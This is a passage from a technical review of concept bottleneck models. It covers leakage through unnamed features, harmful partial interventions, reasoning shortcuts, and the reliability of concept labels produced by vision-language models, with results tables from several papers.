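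How much an incomplete concept list reduces performance depends on the task. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) found that a model using eight dermatological concepts recognised malignant skin lesions almost as well as the original network in one collection of images. It ranked a random malignant lesion above a random benign one 94.7% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the original. But on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a model using 170 general visual concepts had an accuracy of 52.0%, compared with 70.1% for the original network.

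In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) deliberately shortened two complete concept lists, cutting the 112 bird concepts to 22 and the 85 concepts of the animal dataset AwA2 to nine. The table shows each model's classification accuracy with these shortened lists.

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts | 47.9% | 68.2% |
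| Stochastic, hard concepts | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic model | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Network without concepts | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier on the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

All these models use a linear label predictor, and the last row shows the accuracy it could achieve with perfect concept predictions. For the animals, that is 76.2%, so at least 15 percentage points of the embedding model's accuracy must come from information outside the concept list, as with the 40 parts in PartImageNet.

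On the bird task, by contrast, the hard model's low score must come mainly from mispredicted concepts, because the true values of the 22 concepts would allow a score of 84.9%, well above every model in the table. The hard model scored 69.6% with all 112 concepts, probably because the concepts in a long list overlap enough to make up for some mistakes. The extra information in the other bird models may therefore partly replace named concepts that the encoder predicts badly, rather than add unnamed features.

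### Ways around the bottleneck

A hybrid model adds unnamed values *r* to the concept values ĉ, so its answer is f(ĉ, r). Mahinpei and colleagues added one such value, and later experiments have used as many as 500. A hybrid is not strictly a concept bottleneck model, because its answer also depends on *r*.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a residual model, which keeps the contribution of the concepts separate from that of other features. They trained a label predictor on the concepts and froze it, then trained a second predictor on the original network's internal features to make up for what the concepts missed. The model adds the two predictors' class scores. Adding the second predictor raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52.0% to 68.0%, and a user can remove it to see the prediction from the concepts alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the second predictor changed answers only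 where the first was wrong, but they warn that it may dominate the prediction when the concepts are insufficient.

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced the concept embedding model, which stores the extra information in its concept vectors. With 22 concepts and 16 numbers per vector, the label predictor receives 352 numbers instead of 22. One test used photographs of celebrities with six concepts and 256 classes. Six yes-or-no values can distinguish at most 64 classes, but the embedding model was about five percentage points more accurate than a network without concepts.

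The researchers present the vectors as richer versions of the concepts. For "has white wings", the vectors formed two clear groups, one for birds with white wings and one for birds without. Within each group, photographs of the same species lay close together. When they trained a model on only 28 of the 112 bird concepts, a linear classifier could predict the other 84 from its vectors with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for a hybrid model. They count these results as evidence that the vectors are interpretable, although leakage measures are designed to detect this kind of information about the species and other concepts.

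In the same experiments, correcting the hybrids' concepts barely improved their answers, and entering wrong values barely harmed them. The embedding model responded much more strongly, largely because of how it was trained. For each training image, each concept's predicted probability had a 25% chance of being replaced with the true value, so the label predictor learned to use true values. Training hybrids the same way did not make them respond better.

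### The case for harmless leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because a model with an incomplete list and no leakage is too inaccurate to be useful. The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Write *r* for the unnamed values of a hybrid model, and c₋ᵢ for all the concepts except concept *i*. The conditions are then

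sufficiency: I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

localisation: I(y; ĉᵢ | r, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ), for every concept *i*.

Sufficiency means the unnamed values contain all the information in the image that is relevant to the answer and missing from the concepts. Localisation means the value a user can edit adds as much information about the answer as the true concept would. If the unnamed values also encoded "striped chest", for example, the editable value for "striped chest" would add no information, and the left side of the second condition would fall to zero.

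To encourage both properties, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective, the full-intervention loss:

L_int = average of T(f(c, r), y).

This is the usual loss on the answer, computed after replacing every predicted concept with its true value and leaving *r* unchanged. It rewards a model for answering well when a user has corrected every concept. Independent training serves the same purpose by training the label predictor on true concepts, but it has no unnamed values.

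The link to sufficiency has a short proof. With an ideal label predictor, the smallest possible full-intervention loss for a given encoder is the uncertainty about the answer that remains when we know *c* and *r*:

H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c).

The encoder cannot change the first term on the right, so minimising the loss maximises the second term, which is the left side of the sufficiency condition. The proof assumes that corrections leave the bottleneck cleanly divided into true concepts and a remainder, so it cannot show that training achieves localisation.

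Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localisation occurs because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a true concept value that is always in the same place is simpler than encoding the concept a second time in the unnamed values. One experiment supports this. The researcher chose 22 units in an ordinary network and overwrote them with true concept values when computing the full-intervention loss, but never trained them to predict the concepts. Correcting these units then improved the network's answers. The units had also become partial concept detectors. Their values were higher for a photograph with the concept than for one without it about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

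### Twenty-two concepts and 500 unnamed units

The main evidence comes from the bird photographs with 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga used the full-intervention loss to train a hybrid with 500 unnamed units, and compared it with an independently trained model that had only the 22 concepts. The hybrid identified 73.3% of the birds correctly and the independent model 47.6%. Their concept predictions were about equally good, with average ranking scores of 93.7% and 93.9% on the measure just described. Correcting concepts also improved the hybrid's accuracy a lot. After several corrections, it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected, so it must have combined the corrections with other information.

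These results do not show whether the hybrid uses the concepts reasonably. To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the hybrid's label predictor with the independent model's. Both are linear, with one weight for each unit and species. For each species, the test counts how many units have one of the five largest weights in both models.

| Compared with an independent model | Average overlap, out of 5 |
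|---|---|
| Another independent model, trained from a different random start | 4.45 |
| Hybrid with the full-intervention loss | 4.31 |
| Hybrid without it | 2.01 |

The overlap of 4.31 is striking because the hybrid had 522 units available. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that people who call the independent model interpretable have no clear reason to deny that the hybrid is too.

The comparison supports a narrower conclusion because it compares models with each other, not with people. The paper introduces it to address the worry that a leaky model may not use concepts as an expert would, but a birder asked for the five features that best identify a cardinal might choose features that differ from those most important to either model. The models are also similar partly because the full-intervention loss trains the hybrid's label predictor on the same true concept values that the independent model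 learns from.

The five largest weights also leave out most of what distinguishes the hybrid. The unnamed units have no fixed scale, so a small weight on a unit that varies widely can matter more than a large weight on a concept value between 0 and 1. Many small contributions can also add up, and they evidently do here, since the hybrid answers correctly 26 percentage points more often than the independent model even though its concept predictions are no better.

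The benefit of the loss is better established. Espinosa Zarlenga repeated the correction experiments on four more datasets, and hybrids and embedding models trained with the loss again responded strongly to corrections. On one of these, a scene dataset with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga also switched off 75% of the unnamed units at random during training to keep them from memorising the images. Marcou and colleagues found the same effect in their residual stochastic model. With 500 unnamed units, correcting the concepts barely changed accuracy unless the model was trained with the full-intervention loss, in which case accuracy rose about as much as it did with 20 units.

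The loss works less well when the concept values themselves contain the extra information. With nine animal concepts, jointly trained soft models that used the loss were more accurate than independent models before any corrections, but became less accurate as concepts were corrected. Correcting a soft value also erases any extra information in it. Hybrids avoid this because corrections don't change their unnamed values.

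### Corrections that make the answer worse

In October 2026, a second paper showed that benign leakage as defined by Espinosa Zarlenga, who co-wrote it, does not make corrections safe. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

where R_S is the model's average loss after those corrections and R_∅ its average loss without any. A positive value means that correct information made the answers worse on average. The harm is partial if S contains only some of the concepts and full if it contains all of them. Partial harm matters more in practice, because few users will check every concept.

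They construct an example to prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. Suppose the answer is a number, y = c + b·u, where *c* is a named yes-or-no concept, *u* is an unnamed one and *b* is a constant greater than 1. Each concept is present half the time, independently of the other. The encoder predicts *c* wrongly in a share *p* of cases.

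The model's unnamed value *r* records whether *u* differs from the predicted value ĉ, rather than storing *u* directly. The label predictor always recovers *u* by comparing *r* with ĉ. Its answer is therefore off by 1 when ĉ is wrong and correct otherwise, so the average squared error is *p*.

When a user corrects a wrong ĉ, the unnamed value stays the same, so the comparison gives the wrong *u* and the answer is off by *b*. The average squared error rises from *p* to b²p. With *p* at 1% and *b* at 10, it rises from 0.01 to 1. The model is wrong as often as before, but its errors are ten times larger. Increasing *b* can make the harm arbitrarily large, while a smaller *p* brings the model closer to sufficiency.

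The theorem makes precise a caveat in the earlier paper, where Espinosa Zarlenga noted that no property of the concept values alone can guarantee a good response to corrections, because the response also depends on the label predictor. The full-intervention loss would heavily penalise the model in the example, so the theorem is not an argument against that loss. However, the loss only covers the case in which a user has corrected every concept. A label predictor trained on sets of concepts that are either all predicted or all true may never have received a mixture of the two.

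Verghese and colleagues therefore propose a second term, the monotonicity loss. During training, they choose a random set of concepts to correct and one further concept, and penalise any increase in the loss caused by the further correction:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it).

This term adjusts the unnamed values and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, because the model could otherwise reduce the penalty by changing those predictions.

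Marcou and colleagues address the mismatch between corrected concepts and unchanged unnamed values more directly, by updating the unnamed values too. Their model learns how strongly the two vary together for each image. For one concept and one unnamed unit, a correction that changes the concept's score by *d* changes the unit's expected score by

(covariance of concept and unit / variance of concept) · d.

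With a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, raising the concept's score by 2 would raise the unit's score by 1. In principle, this could fix the example in the theorem, where *r* should have changed along with ĉ. Marcou and colleagues report that their model was more accurate than the embedding model after the first few corrections on the 22-concept bird data. They acknowledge that the update does little if the learned covariances are small.

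### How large the harm is

Verghese and colleagues first measured harm in simulations with five named concepts, so they could check all 120 orders in which a user could correct the concepts. Without either loss, 84% of the orders at some point gave worse results than making no corrections. Harm after all five corrections and the share of harmful orders both increased as the unnamed features had more influence on the answer, but the largest partial harm did not.

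For the bird dataset, they drew up 80 different lists of 50 concepts from its 312 attributes. For each list, they trained three hybrids with 32 unnamed units: one with neither new loss, one with the full-intervention loss and one with both. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders.

Without the new losses, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198. With the full-intervention loss, correcting them reduced the average loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the correction orders still passed through a harmful state. Adding the monotonicity loss cut this to 51.4%. Species accuracy was about 78% in all three versions. The mean squared error of the concept predictions was 0.141 without the new losses, 0.156 with the full-intervention loss, and 0.146 with both.

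The harm behind the 91.2% share was very small. Verghese and colleagues counted a state as harmful if it raised the average loss by more than 0.00000001. With the full-intervention loss, the worst intermediate state raised it by 0.0054 on average across the models. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct species, so this is equivalent to that probability falling from 70% to 69.6%. With both losses, the worst increase was 0.0004, equivalent to a fall from 70% to 69.97%.

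These are averages over all test photographs, so they can hide larger effects that cancel out. A correction might turn a right answer into a wrong one for one bird and do the reverse for another, and it would still count as harmless under the definition. A user who corrects a single photograph needs to know how often corrections make right answers wrong, which the average does not show. The random orders also differ from real use, since someone who marks a crown as black will probably also remove "red crown" before reading the answer.

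Corrections helped just as little. Correcting all 50 concepts improved the average loss by only 0.0019, equivalent to a rise from 70% to 70.1%. In the experiments with 22 concepts, full correction raised the accuracy of Marcou and colleagues' model from 68% to above 90%. A likely reason is that those experiments used species-level labels, so each correction partly revealed the answer, whereas Verghese and colleagues used the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph. If so, the strong response to corrections that supports the case for harmless leakage may depend heavily on the labels. The training also differed in other ways, including a lower weight on the full-intervention loss, so a direct comparison would need to vary only the labels.

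### Whether such a model relies on its concepts

If corrections change a model's answers in the right direction, the model relies on its concepts to some extent, but it may also rely on other information. To measure this, Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, remove the other information by replacing each image's distribution of unnamed values with one that is the same for every image. The sidechannel independence score is the share of answers that stay the same after this change. A score of 100% means that the unnamed values never decide the answer.

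In the residual model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, dropping the second predictor lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 68% to 52%, so that predictor must change the answer for at least 16% of the images.

Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy had low scores. This was true even when the task was adding two handwritten digits, where the concepts were sufficient and the label predictors were flexible enough to compute the sum from them. Ordinary training does not favour named values over unnamed ones when both help to predict the answer.

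Unnamed values can also help a linear label predictor by supplying combinations of named concepts that no weighted sum can express, such as "exactly one of these two". They therefore do not always contain features missing from the concept list.

Debot and Marra also propose penalizing the difference between a model's answers with and without the unnamed values. On the digit task, flexible models trained with this penalty could be accurate without using the unnamed values. In another test, a linear model judged from photographs whether celebrities were young. Many of its largest weights were on unnamed units until the penalty moved the largest weights to concepts such as grey hair. Accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%, so the model trained without the penalty had hardly needed the unnamed information it relied on.

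This penalty conflicts with the sufficiency condition when a concept list is incomplete. Sufficiency requires the unnamed values to contain all the relevant information that the concepts lack, while the penalty discourages the use of that information. Choosing between them means deciding how much accuracy to give up for answers that the named concepts can explain.

Espinosa Zarlenga defends partial explanations because experts also explain their judgements only partially. The paper adds that with an incomplete list, a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either, and is much less accurate. This argument conflates explaining the bird's species with explaining the model's answer. An incomplete list never fully explains why a bird belongs to its species. But if a model has hard concepts and no unnamed values, the listed concepts determine its answer, including its mistakes,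 even if the concept predictions are poorly grounded.

Suppose two species of gull share every concept on the list. A model without leakage has to give both the same score, so a user can see that it cannot tell them apart. A hybrid may confidently name the right species while displaying the same concepts for both, so the list does not explain its choice. For someone who only wants to know the species, the hybrid is clearly better. A doctor deciding whether to accept a diagnosis may care more about knowing when the listed findings were not enough to determine it.

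A system could provide this information if its label predictor is linear, because each class score is then a sum of contributions from named and unnamed values. Suppose one gull species scores 3 points higher than the other and the named concepts contribute none of the difference. The system could show this to the user, who would then know that the listed concepts explain why the bird is a gull but not why the model chose that species.

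## Concepts that people did not label example by example

Labels tie a concept value to its name. Labeling by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers also train models with few concept labels or none. Some use the answers and a rule that links concepts to answers to determine what each concept means. Others use a language model to generate the concepts and a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, to identify which images show them. With either method, a concept value can get the wrong name even when the model's answers are right.

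### Two bits and their exclusive-or

Suppose each input shows two bits, and the answer is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The label predictor applies this rule from the start, and training uses only the answers. An encoder that inverts both bits then makes no mistakes, just like one that reads both correctly.

| True bits | Inverted bits | Answer from either pair |
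|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The inverting encoder has 100% task accuracy and 0% concept accuracy. More data of the same kind would not help, because the two encoders have the same loss on every example.

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a model applies a fixed rule and reaches high or even perfect accuracy with concepts that differ from the true ones (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025, *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*). The term comes from neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logical rules. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) formally defines a shortcut as a remapping of the true concepts that changes at least one of them and is still optimal for the given rule.

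*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. In its example, a network must assign four digits to its outputs using only addition problems, and it can swap 1 and 2 without violating any of them. This can happen, for instance, if 1 and 2 appear only in problems that add them to each other.

A shortcut does harm once the situation changes. Bortolotti and colleagues mention a driving system that confuses pedestrians with red lights. The car has to stop for both, so its decisions are correct until it meets a case where the difference matters.

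### When the answers determine the concepts

Whether a task allows shortcuts is partly a matter of counting. Assume that the input always reveals the true concepts and that these always determine the answer. Write *f* for the fixed rule and a(c) for the concept values that the encoder produces when the true values are *c*. The number of shortcuts is then

(number of functions *a* with f(a(c)) = f(c) for every *c* in the training data) − 1,

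where the 1 stands for the correct encoder. Bortolotti and colleagues take this count from Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*.

Each of the four combinations of the two bits has two outputs that lead to the right answer, the combination itself and its inverse. An encoder can choose between them separately for each combination, so 2⁴ = 16 encoders make no mistakes, and 15 of these are shortcuts. If the encoder has to read each bit separately, the only remaining shortcut is to invert both bits. A single labelled bit rules this out. So does a second task that uses the same concepts, such as predicting whether both bits are 1, because a model with inverted bits would get it wrong.

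In most concept bottleneck models, the label predictor also has to learn the rule, which makes more shortcuts possible. For example, the encoder could compute the exclusive-or itself and store it in the first concept value, which the label predictor could then copy. Bortolotti and colleagues call such a pair of encoder and label predictor a joint reasoning shortcut. In a small version of a task with two digits, they count 64 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 with a learned one.

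Their definition allows an encoder to reorder the concepts or recode their values as long as the label predictor compensates, because concepts learned without labels have no names at first. A model that learns the rule but inverts both bits therefore counts as having the intended concepts, since anyone could rename them after comparing its outputs with a few labelled examples. But if a concept is already labelled "bone spur" on the user's screen, the inversion makes every displayed value wrong.

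Bortolotti and colleagues also prove when training on answers is enough. They make one more assumption, that the label predictor never becomes more confident by mixing two combinations of concepts that lead to different answers. If no encoder and label predictor with all-or-nothing outputs form a joint shortcut, then every model that fits the training answers as well as possible has the intended concepts and rule, up to harmless recoding. This condition is hard to check in practice because doing so requires the true concepts, the true rule and a list of the concept combinations in the training data.

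### Sums, parities and a missing combination

Bortolotti and colleagues tested the theory on pairs of handwritten digits. In one task, the answer is the sum of the digits, which allows no shortcuts. For example, when the addition rule is fixed, two sevens add up to 14 only if the encoder maps a seven to 7. In another task, the answer is whether the sum is odd or even. The encoder can then map every even digit to 0 and every odd digit to 1, and the model still gets every answer right. A third task uses Clevr pictures of two to four simple objects, and a logical formula sorts the pictures into three classes.

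The table shows three of their models, none of which had concept labels. DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system, received the correct rule, and the other two had to learn it. The numbers are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Sum: answers / concepts | Odd or even: answers / concepts | Clevr: answers / concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rule given | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.43 | 0.99 / 0.25 |
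| DeepProbLog variant, rule learned | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.07 | 0.99 / 0.22 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.90 / 0.09 | 0.99 / 0.19 |

The models found the right concepts except where the theory allows shortcuts. All of them processed the two digits separately. This restriction removed 14 of the 15 shortcuts for the two bits, but it still leaves too many in the parity task, where the models tended to merge different digits. This fits a preference for the simplest solution.

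Marconato and colleagues had already concluded from theory and experiments that reasoning shortcuts are hard to deal with. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) links them to the optima of the loss function and discusses the limits of two natural remedies, concept labels and training the network to reconstruct its input. Bortolotti and colleagues tried reconstruction, spreading predictions evenly over the possible concept values, and training the encoder to give altered versions of the same image the same concepts. None of the three improved the concepts or the learned rule, although the last stopped the encoder from merging digits.

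Concept labels helped, but even a full set was not enough. In another version of the parity task, the training data contained every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit these data by subtracting the second digit's parity from the first's, which gives the wrong answer only for the missing pairs. Trained only on the answers, the concept bottleneck model scored 0.99 on familiar pairs and 0.01 on the missing kind. Labels for all concepts raised the score on the missing kind only to 0.40. It reached 0.97 when the researchers also trained the label predictor directly on true concepts, but that training did not help without the concept labels.

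High task accuracy in such a model therefore shows that, for the combinations that occurred in training, the encoder separates inputs that need different answers. It is evidence about individual concepts only if no other assignment of concepts would have fitted the answers equally well.

### The label-free recipe

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) replaced human concept labels with the output of existing AI models. Their method converts any image network into a concept bottleneck model in a few hours. They were the first to build such a model for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

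A language model first lists visible features that could help to recognise each class, and a program then filters the list. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which applies a similar procedure to medical images, drops phrases longer than 50 characters, phrases too close in meaning to a class name or to another phrase, and phrases that match none of the training images well.

Next comes the scoring. CLIP, the vision-language model that Oikarinen and colleagues used, turns an image into a list of numbers *u* and a phrase into a list of numbers *v*. Their cosine similarity,

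u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

is high if the phrase fits the image. A new layer on top of the original network learns to reproduce these scores from the network's own features, with one output per phrase. Finally, a linear label predictor learns to compute the class from these outputs, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero.

No one has to check any concept on any image, and the filters do not test whether a phrase names something visible. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) lists phrases that passed the original filters for bird species. The label-free model's concepts included "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "loud, rasping voice", and a later model's included "a trackpad or mouse". CLIP still gives every photograph a score for these phrases, and the label predictor can use the scores if they differ between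 species. The label-free model loses accuracy when given true concepts, which also suggests that it relies on something other than the named features.

### Why random words can work

A stricter test replaces the concepts with phrases unrelated to the task. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies that found a long enough list of random words can match the accuracy of concepts chosen by people or language models. About half as many words as the network has features may be enough.

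The reason is simple algebra. Suppose a network describes an image by two numbers, *a* and *b*, and two meaningless concepts have the values 2a + b and a − b. If these values are 7 and 2, then *a* must be 3 and *b* must be 1. The label predictor can therefore recover the network's full description of the image using only weighted sums of the concept values.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, extend the argument to networks with many features. A network may have *d* features, but these often vary together, so that *m* underlying numbers determine them all. If the relation is linear, the features are Uz, where *z* is the list of *m* numbers and *U* is a fixed matrix whose columns are perpendicular and of length one. Let *P* be a matrix of random weights that turns the features into *K* concept values, c = PUz. If *K* is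 at least *m*, then

features = U(PU)⁺c,

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which here solves the equations for *z*. The number of random concepts needed thus depends on *m*, which can be much smaller than *d*. Real features are unlikely to follow a linear relation exactly, but Schmalwasser and colleagues also found in experiments that random concepts can achieve competitive accuracy.

High accuracy in a model with a long concept list and a flexible label predictor shows that the concept values preserve the information in the original network, but it doesn't show whether the concept names fit. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* inserts a non-linear layer between the concept values and the label predictor to try to make accuracy depend on how relevant the concepts are.

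### Bounding boxes and a limit on concepts

VLG-CBM (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) addresses both weaknesses of the label-free method. It replaces CLIP's similarity scores with Grounding DINO, a detector that draws a box around whatever a phrase describes. A concept counts as absent if no box for its phrase meets a confidence threshold. Training can also include the contents of a box as a separate image, which makes the encoder less likely to use the background.

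The other change limits how many concepts a decision can use. The number of effective concepts is the average number of non-zero weights per class in the label predictor. Srivastava and colleagues showed that random concepts lose their advantage as this number falls, and proposed comparing models only when they have the same number of effective concepts, such as five. A label predictor can no longer reconstruct hundreds of features when it uses only five random sums.

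De Santis and colleagues tested this by training VLG-CBM on the CUB photographs with random words as concepts, each with "bird" in front, such as "bird pizza". They measured concept use slightly differently, as the average number of concepts that make up 95% of the total contribution to a class score. VLG-CBM came close to the original network's 76.7% accuracy with only one or two random phrases per prediction.

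The fault comes from how the model gets its labels. To save computing time, VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain classes in advance and runs the detector only on images of those classes. If "bird pizza" is assigned only to the cardinal class, the detector can mark it as present only in photographs of cardinals, so an encoder trained to predict "bird pizza" learns to recognise cardinals. The boxes and the limit cannot prevent this, because a single concept value is enough to identify the class.

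When De Santis and colleagues ran the detector on every image for every concept, accuracy fell substantially for both real concepts and random words. Real concepts were slightly better than random words when few concepts were allowed per prediction. Their own method finds recurring patterns in the original network's features and asks GPT-4.1 to name them. With this method, real concepts had a clear lead at three to five concepts per prediction, but the lead disappeared at ten or more. Even under a strict limit, random words were far more accurate than guessing. A model's lead over random words at the same limit is therefore more useful than its accuracy alone, which includes whatever random words achieve.

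### Machine labels compared with human ones

In the journal version of the 2025 paper, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) measured how often the machine labels are right, which a random-word test does not do. They used three datasets that have human or exact concept labels. Shapes3D contains computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, and the task is to detect a red pill-shaped object. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts, and the task is to predict gender. CUB has its usual 112 concepts and 200 species. Every model used the dataset's own list of concepts, so invented phrases could not affect the result.

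The researchers first compared the labels. In the table, precision is the share of the machine's "present" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of present concepts that the machine labels as present. Both are averaged over label classes and concepts. LLaVA is a vision-language model that answers questions about images.

| Annotator | Shapes3D: precision / recall | CelebA: precision / recall | CUB: precision / recall |
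|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Surprisingly, the models did worst on the simplest pictures. Debole and colleagues suspect that computer-generated scenes differ too much from the photographs these models learned from. The concept names may also be part of the problem. The Shapes3D list distinguishes "slightly big object" from "big object" and "azure" from "blue", and nobody could apply such labels reliably without knowing the range of sizes and colours in the dataset.

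Grounding DINO's near-perfect precision on birds is suspicious for a different reason. Crowdworkers disagreed with CUB's species-level labels in about 18% of cases, so an annotator that looked only at each photograph should disagree with those labels more often than Grounding DINO did. If the detector searched only for concepts already assigned to the correct species, as in the original VLG-CBM, that would explain its precision.

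LLaVA had similar help. According to the 2025 preprint, its prompt gave the correct class before asking about a concept. For the celebrities, the class is the person's gender, so the prompt gave LLaVA the answer to the task before asking whether someone was wearing lipstick.

All three annotators are small by current standards, and Debole and colleagues expect that larger models might do better. De Santis and colleagues tested a stronger model, GPT-4.1, on bird photographs. When given example images of the concept, it agreed with the crowdworkers' labels for 69% of judgements when it labelled 25 photographs at once, and for 74% when it labelled them one at a time. Without the example images, agreement for batches of 25 was 66%. The crowdworkers' own mistakes limit how high agreement can go.

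When a machine labels the concepts, whether its mistakes follow a pattern matters more than how often it makes them. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain that random mistakes can cancel out over many images, while consistent ones become part of the concept. If the annotator marks "clouds" whenever it finds sky, the encoder will learn to detect sky and label it "clouds". Its accuracy will still appear high if the test labels come from the same annotator.

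Some post-hoc concept bottleneck models borrow human labels from another dataset. This carries a different risk, because a concept may not look the same in the new images even if its definition is the same. Schmalwasser and colleagues give an upper bound on the resulting error, with a term that grows with how easily a classifier can tell the two sets of images apart. A large difference between the sets therefore suggests that the concepts could be wrong but doesn't prove it.

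### What models learn from machine labels

Debole and colleagues then trained five models. One was a standard concept bottleneck model that learned from human labels, and another learned from LLaVA's answers. The other three were the label-free model, VLG-CBM and LaBo, which feeds CLIP's similarity scores directly to the label predictor.

They scored answers by F1 and concepts by how well the predicted values rank images with a concept above images without it. To measure leakage, they trained simple classifiers on growing subsets of the concepts, starting with those least related to the answer, and measured how much better the classifiers did with predicted concept values than with true ones. The leakage score ranges from 0 to 1. The table lists the answer, concept and leakage scores in that order.

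| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.91 / 0.10 |
| LLaVA's labels | 0.54 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.43 / 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| Label-free | 0.96 / 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.79 / 0.02 |

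The concept scores are best used to compare models with each other. The label-free model's score of 0.31 on Shapes3D would normally mean worse than chance, because it is below 0.5, but later work by the same group reports a score of 0.72.

On CelebA's celebrity photographs, the three vision-language models predicted gender better than the model with human labels, although their concepts were much worse. On Shapes3D, the label-free model found the red pill almost as reliably as the standard model, although its concept score was less than a third as high. Its leakage score was 0.64, so its concept values contained much information about the answer that the true concepts in the same subsets did not. The model trained on LLaVA's labels had almost the maximum leakage on CelebA, and the prompt, which revealed the person's gender, probably contributed.

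The results on birds are harder to interpret. The label-free model identified species almost as accurately as the standard model, even though its concepts were poor and it had hardly any measured leakage. However, CUB's species-level labels make leakage hard to detect, and Debole and colleagues warn that inaccurate answers also lower the leakage score. The model's accuracy more likely comes from its image network, which had already learned to classify these species. Combinations of the network's features can preserve that information even when they are badly named, as the random concepts did. LaBo had no such network, and its F1 score for species was only 0.27.

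Debole and colleagues also measured disentanglement, which is high if each predicted value contains information about only one true concept. The standard model scored between 0.74 and 0.99. The models with machine labels scored below 0.4, except for VLG-CBM on the birds, which reached 0.60. Across models and datasets, disentanglement rose with concept accuracy, but leakage was not correlated with it.

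These comparisons required datasets that already had concept labels. For models without a fixed list of concepts, Alshami and colleagues use measures that need no labels, including a comparison of attribution maps across images. Models that find concepts with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's features into many rarely active parts, did better on these measures, but a concept can be perfectly consistent and still have the wrong name.

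### Adding 340 labelled examples

If machine labels are unreliable and human labels are expensive, a small number of human labels may be a good compromise. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) introduces VH-CBM, which needs concept labels for only a few hundred images. It uses a vision-language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that describe the images, but not that model's concept labels.

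For each concept, a statistical method called a Gaussian process spreads the human labels to images with similar embeddings. The similarity of two images with embeddings *z* and *z′* is proportional to

exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²),

where ρ is a distance that the method learns. At a distance of ρ, a labelled image has about 61% of its full influence, and at three times that distance about 1%. Far from any labelled image, the prediction becomes uncertain, which also shows where another human label would be most useful.

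The researchers started with 40 labelled images and added 60 at a time until they had 340, which is 0.7% of the training images in Shapes3D and 7% in CUB. They tested one version with CLIP's embeddings and another with embeddings from DINOv3, a network trained on images alone. They also added Derma, a dataset of skin lesion images in which the concepts are seven types of lesion and the answer is benign or malignant. The table shows F1 scores for concepts and answers.

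| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA | Derma | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
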